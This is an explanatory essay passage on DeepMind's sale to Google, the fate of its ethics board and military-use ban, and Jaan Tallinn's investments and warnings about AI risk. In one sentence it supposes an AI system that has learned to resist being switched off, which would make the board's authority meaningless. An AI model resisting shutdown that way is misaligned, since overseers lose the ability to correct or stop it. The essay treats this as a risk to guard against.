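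Musk may also have had a commercial motive. He offered to buy DeepMind with shares in Tesla, his car maker, and Olson writes that he wanted DeepMind's researchers to work on self-driving cars. The founders turned him down, partly because they did not trust him with AGI. He had seldom been in touch with Hassabis and had no seat on the board, so his stake can't have let him watch the company very closely. According to Mallaby, he also boasted to Page about his stake, which may have helped to interest Google in DeepMind. Suleyman used Musk's name in the negotiations, but Musk is not a source of the ethics-board condition in any of these accounts.

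### Tallinn's place in these accounts

Soon after the sale, someone wrote online, without giving a source, that Legg, Tallinn and others at DeepMind appeared to have used the deal to get AI safety discussed at the highest level in Google. The claim looks like a guess based on Tallinn's fears about AI and his connection with DeepMind, both of which were well known by then.

Olson is more helpful because she describes something Tallinn asked for. He met Hassabis at Winter Intelligence, an AI conference in Oxford, where he approached Hassabis after his talk and suggested a Skype call. Tallinn told Olson that Yudkowsky had little influence outside his own small community, and that he thought he could take Yudkowsky's ideas to people who would listen to him but not to Yudkowsky. After investing, he urged DeepMind to pay more attention to safety and to hire specialists who would work on keeping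 AI in line with human values. He knew that Hassabis was less worried than he was.

This is the clearest evidence that Tallinn pressed DeepMind, though Olson probably heard it from Tallinn himself. It also shows that he wanted a team of specialists to look for ways to make a powerful system do what people intend, which was not the ethics board's job. The board would decide who was in charge of such a system, and its authority would mean little if the system had learned to resist being switched off, the danger Tallinn had described to Edge. The ethics-board condition is much closer to Suleyman's worry about a careless corporate owner than to Tallinn's.

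Tallinn could still have influenced the condition indirectly. Olson writes that before Facebook approached DeepMind, its backers had wanted AI developed as cautiously as possible, so Zuckerberg's offer forced the founders to think about what a different kind of owner might do. That description fits Tallinn and Musk but not Thiel, the largest investor, who Olson says wanted AI to arrive sooner.

As a director, Tallinn very probably also knew about the condition before the public did. DeepMind signed the Review Agreement in the year before the sale, and a contract that important would ordinarily go before the board. He may have argued for the condition there, or only approved what the founders had already negotiated.

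The published excerpt about the sale from Mallaby's book does not name Tallinn, and neither does the account of it that ABS News Service reprinted. These omissions are weak evidence, because an editor choosing an excerpt favours the best-known people, and a director with about 1% of the shares is easy to leave out. His absence from Suleyman's list of backers is stronger evidence, but only about the bargaining. Suleyman wanted names that would make Google believe DeepMind could survive without it, and Tallinn did not have enough money for that.

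## What became of the ethics board and of Tallinn's strategy

### The board's first years

Neither Google nor DeepMind publicly named the ethics board's members. When Hodson asked about the Review Agreement in 2019, five years after the sale, DeepMind refused to answer his detailed questions and said ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how often the board met or whether Google listened to it.

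According to Mallaby's history of DeepMind, the ethics board first met in August 2015, nineteen months after the sale, at Musk's company SpaceX, and reached no conclusions. Musk then helped to found OpenAI, which set out to build AGI in competition with DeepMind.

Good outside members for a board like this are hard to find. The people who know most about AGI often want to help build it, and a seat on the board would let them see what a competitor is doing. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who later offered to help fund DeepMind's independence, also helped start OpenAI, according to Semafor.

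DeepMind's handling of oversight is easier to see in its health care work. Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for the ethics board, ran a division that gave hospitals software to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. He set up an Independent Review Panel to oversee the division. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and people familiar with the event told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed. Bracken quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly window-dressing. DeepMind said it did not recall the exchange, and the panel's chairman argued that its members had unusual freedom to speak in public.

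In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google products or services. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent. But the panel could not stop the merger, and Google could reorganise a part of DeepMind at any time.

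### Project Mario

By then the founders had been trying for some time to get stronger protection. Google had reorganised in 2015 under a parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind used the code name Project Mario for its talks about becoming more independent within the group.

Mallaby describes a plan for a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each company's members voted together, either company would have needed at least two of the independents to outvote the other. This was a large concession to ask of Alphabet, which owned all of DeepMind and paid for its losses. Much would also have depended on who chose the independents.

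In 2016 the plan got as far as a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that precedes the full contract and usually leaves both sides free to walk away. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, resisted the plan for good commercial reasons. Page had accepted the original condition when AGI seemed remote, but Google's executives now said repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI.

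The founders looked for a way to leave Google. They planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman committed $1 billion. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on an interview with Mallaby, reports that lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let DeepMind go. Suleyman had been at least partly bluffing in 2013 when he told Google that DeepMind had rich backers, but this time he and Hassabis had Hoffman's pledge.

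DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, about $660 million. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted roughly eighteen months, and the full $5 billion seven and a half years. The losses had also grown from £282 million in 2017, and an independent DeepMind might have lost the fees Alphabet companies paid for its services.

Money could not settle the matter anyway, because Google owned DeepMind and did not have to sell it. The founders' best threat was to resign and take the researchers with them. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, so the threat was believable. But a source close to DeepMind told him that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with all their money from the sale.

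Google ended the talks in 2021, and DeepMind told its staff in late April. Olson first reported this in the Wall Street Journal, and The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) summarises her report. The founders had proposed, among other things, giving DeepMind the legal structure of a non-profit, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after it had invested so much money.

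Olson also reported that a different body, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Most of the council's members were senior Google executives, whereas the founders had asked for a board that Google could not control. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company still had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

Olson's report left the status of the original ethics board unclear, so the Review Agreement may still formally exist, but it would be difficult to enforce. If DeepMind and Google are the only parties to it, only DeepMind can sue Google for breaking it, and Google appoints DeepMind's directors, who would have to decide to sue. The senior barristers who drafted the agreement may have solved this problem, for instance by giving the founders rights of their own, but nobody has published the text.

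DeepMind has since moved closer to its owner. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. On 5 August 2026, Hassabis and Pichai announced that Hassabis would give up the title of chief executive and become chairman (Sen, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs DeepMind from California and reports to Pichai, but he does not have the title of chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). Google denied that power was shifting to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

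Independence might not have made DeepMind safer. According to Axios, Google, the owner Hassabis could not break away from, may now be his biggest advantage, because its cash lets DeepMind's scientists do research without worrying much about revenue. OpenAI has had to test advertising while it loses billions of dollars a year. An independent DeepMind would have needed money too, and its investors might have pushed it as hard as Google did. The founders' nine-member board could have resisted some of that pressure, but only as long as DeepMind had funding.

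### The ban on military use

The sale agreement also ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. The outcome of this promise is easier to judge because it applied immediately and did not depend on anyone deciding that a program counted as AGI.

For several years Google had a similar rule for the whole company. In 2018, after an outcry over a defence contract called Project Maven, it published AI Principles promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nolan reports that Google removed this promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

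DeepMind develops Gemini, so the Pentagon can now use the laboratory's most important work. Google may have formally cancelled the ban in the sale agreement, or it may hold that the ban never covered models built after the 2023 merger. Either way, the ban no longer achieves what the founders wanted.

More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's limits "meaningless weasel words". Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, tried to win the support of Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and resigned in June after months of argument inside the company. A group in the London office began a campaign for a union, which Google has declined to recognise voluntarily. Nolan describes staff appealing to executives, the public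 and a union, but does not mention anyone taking the matter to an ethics board. The dispute was close to the kind Suleyman had in mind when he proposed one.

### Tallinn and Anthropic

Tallinn lost his shares and his seat on DeepMind's board when the company was sold to Google. He tried the same approach again when Dario Amodei left OpenAI, leading Anthropic's $124 million Series A. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested in that round.

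Tallinn had been a director of DeepMind himself, but at Anthropic he changed this one part of his strategy and argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had moved to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser had spent years working on the arguments about AI risk and could be useful on a board without Tallinn's money or fame.

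Tallinn also had a better case for saying that his money displaced venture capital. He has written that the founders could easily have raised the same amount from venture capital firms, perhaps on better terms, but did not want those firms' profit motive to play a big part in their early plans.

But the effect did not last. By April 2023 Google, which had bought DeepMind, had invested $300 million in Anthropic, more than twice the entire Series A. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange, on 21 December 2026. Funds that track the index will then have to buy Anthropic's shares, whatever their managers think about AI.

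### Tallinn's verdict in 2023

By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, not all of them in AI. That spring his Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

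"Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor in April. He complained that people in the labs were worried in private but tried in public to avoid any steps to deal with the problem. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than any other lab he had seen. It had held back its chatbot, Claude, to work on safety, and it supported government oversight. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be developing the technology at all, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train new models.

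This is a narrower failure than the phrase suggests. Tallinn had hoped that investors who understood the danger would influence the people building AI, and he was now saying that those people did understand it. They would not act on it together and in public when doing so would hurt their own companies. Their not signing a petition is limited evidence of that, since a company might reasonably doubt that its rivals would keep to a pause. There is stronger evidence from DeepMind, where Hassabis and Suleyman spent years trying to put their technology beyond the control of one company and failed because DeepMind's owner refused.

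### Whether investors like him fuelled a race

People who defend investments like Tallinn's say that somebody was going to build these systems, and that it is better for those at the front to take the risks seriously. They can cite Anthropic, which in 2026 refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others signed deals for classified work much like Google's. According to Nolan, the Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Even so, Anthropic kept its limits on military use, while DeepMind's gave way. The difference probably has more to do with who owned each company than with who bought its early shares, since DeepMind's founders could object to a military contract but had no power to refuse one on Google's behalf.

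Critics reply that careful people have made the race faster. One argues that Anthropic's early researchers were in effect "moderate accelerationists", speeding up AI while believing that they were making it safer. This critic thinks people worried about AI should have agreed not to help start another AGI company. He or she also distrusts oversight boards, because companies that dislike a board's decisions can put their own people on it, reorganise it or ignore it. DeepMind's history is good evidence for this view of boards.

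Tallinn has answered some of these criticisms online. He does not think AI would have arrived much later without his money. He describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. If AI advances quickly, his shares should rise in value, giving him more to donate when his gifts matter most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme he supports, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. He says about half of his giving does not appear in its lists.

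If every worried investor reasons that a company will find the money anyway, together they may supply much of what it needs. Tallinn accepts this as a fair objection when judging a general policy rather than a single purchase. He also says that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so his policy works badly if very powerful AI comes soon. Anthropic's move to the stock market should ease that problem, though perhaps late.

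Another investor who fears AI turned down the chance to buy into Anthropic and says he does not regret it. He did not want to seem to approve of its plans, and he thought owning shares might bias his judgement of the company. Tallinn took these worries seriously and discussed his own investment in the company with Yudkowsky around the time he made it. He has since tried to imagine a world in which he had refused, and does not find it obviously better.

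Tallinn is more convincing than his critics about money, because Anthropic would probably have found other investors and DeepMind already had Thiel. The critics are more convincing about reputation, which is harder to measure. Tallinn thinks it plausible that investors known for caring about safety helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. An AI laboratory depends on its researchers, and some of those who joined might have stayed away from a company with ordinary backers.

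### A call to stop training

In December 2026 Tallinn went further than he had in 2023, telling the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). AI now helps to build more AI, he said, and "that process needs to stop". This was the argument about recursive self-improvement that had first persuaded him, but he now described the process as already under way. He would let people keep using current models during the halt.

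This time Tallinn addressed governments, and said that none of them had realised what was coming. He praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of the most advanced models from Anthropic, a company he had helped to fund.

The limit on computing power that Tallinn proposed in 2023 may also have become harder to set. In the same week, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that most of the Claude models of 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A cap at that level would have allowed most of them.

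The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's own calls for regulation as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, and that others regard dire predictions as advertising. Tallinn could be suspected of the first motive if he still owns Anthropic shares, because a halt would protect companies that already have strong models on sale. But investors in such a company are paying in large part for models it has yet to build, so a halt would probably cost him a great deal of money.
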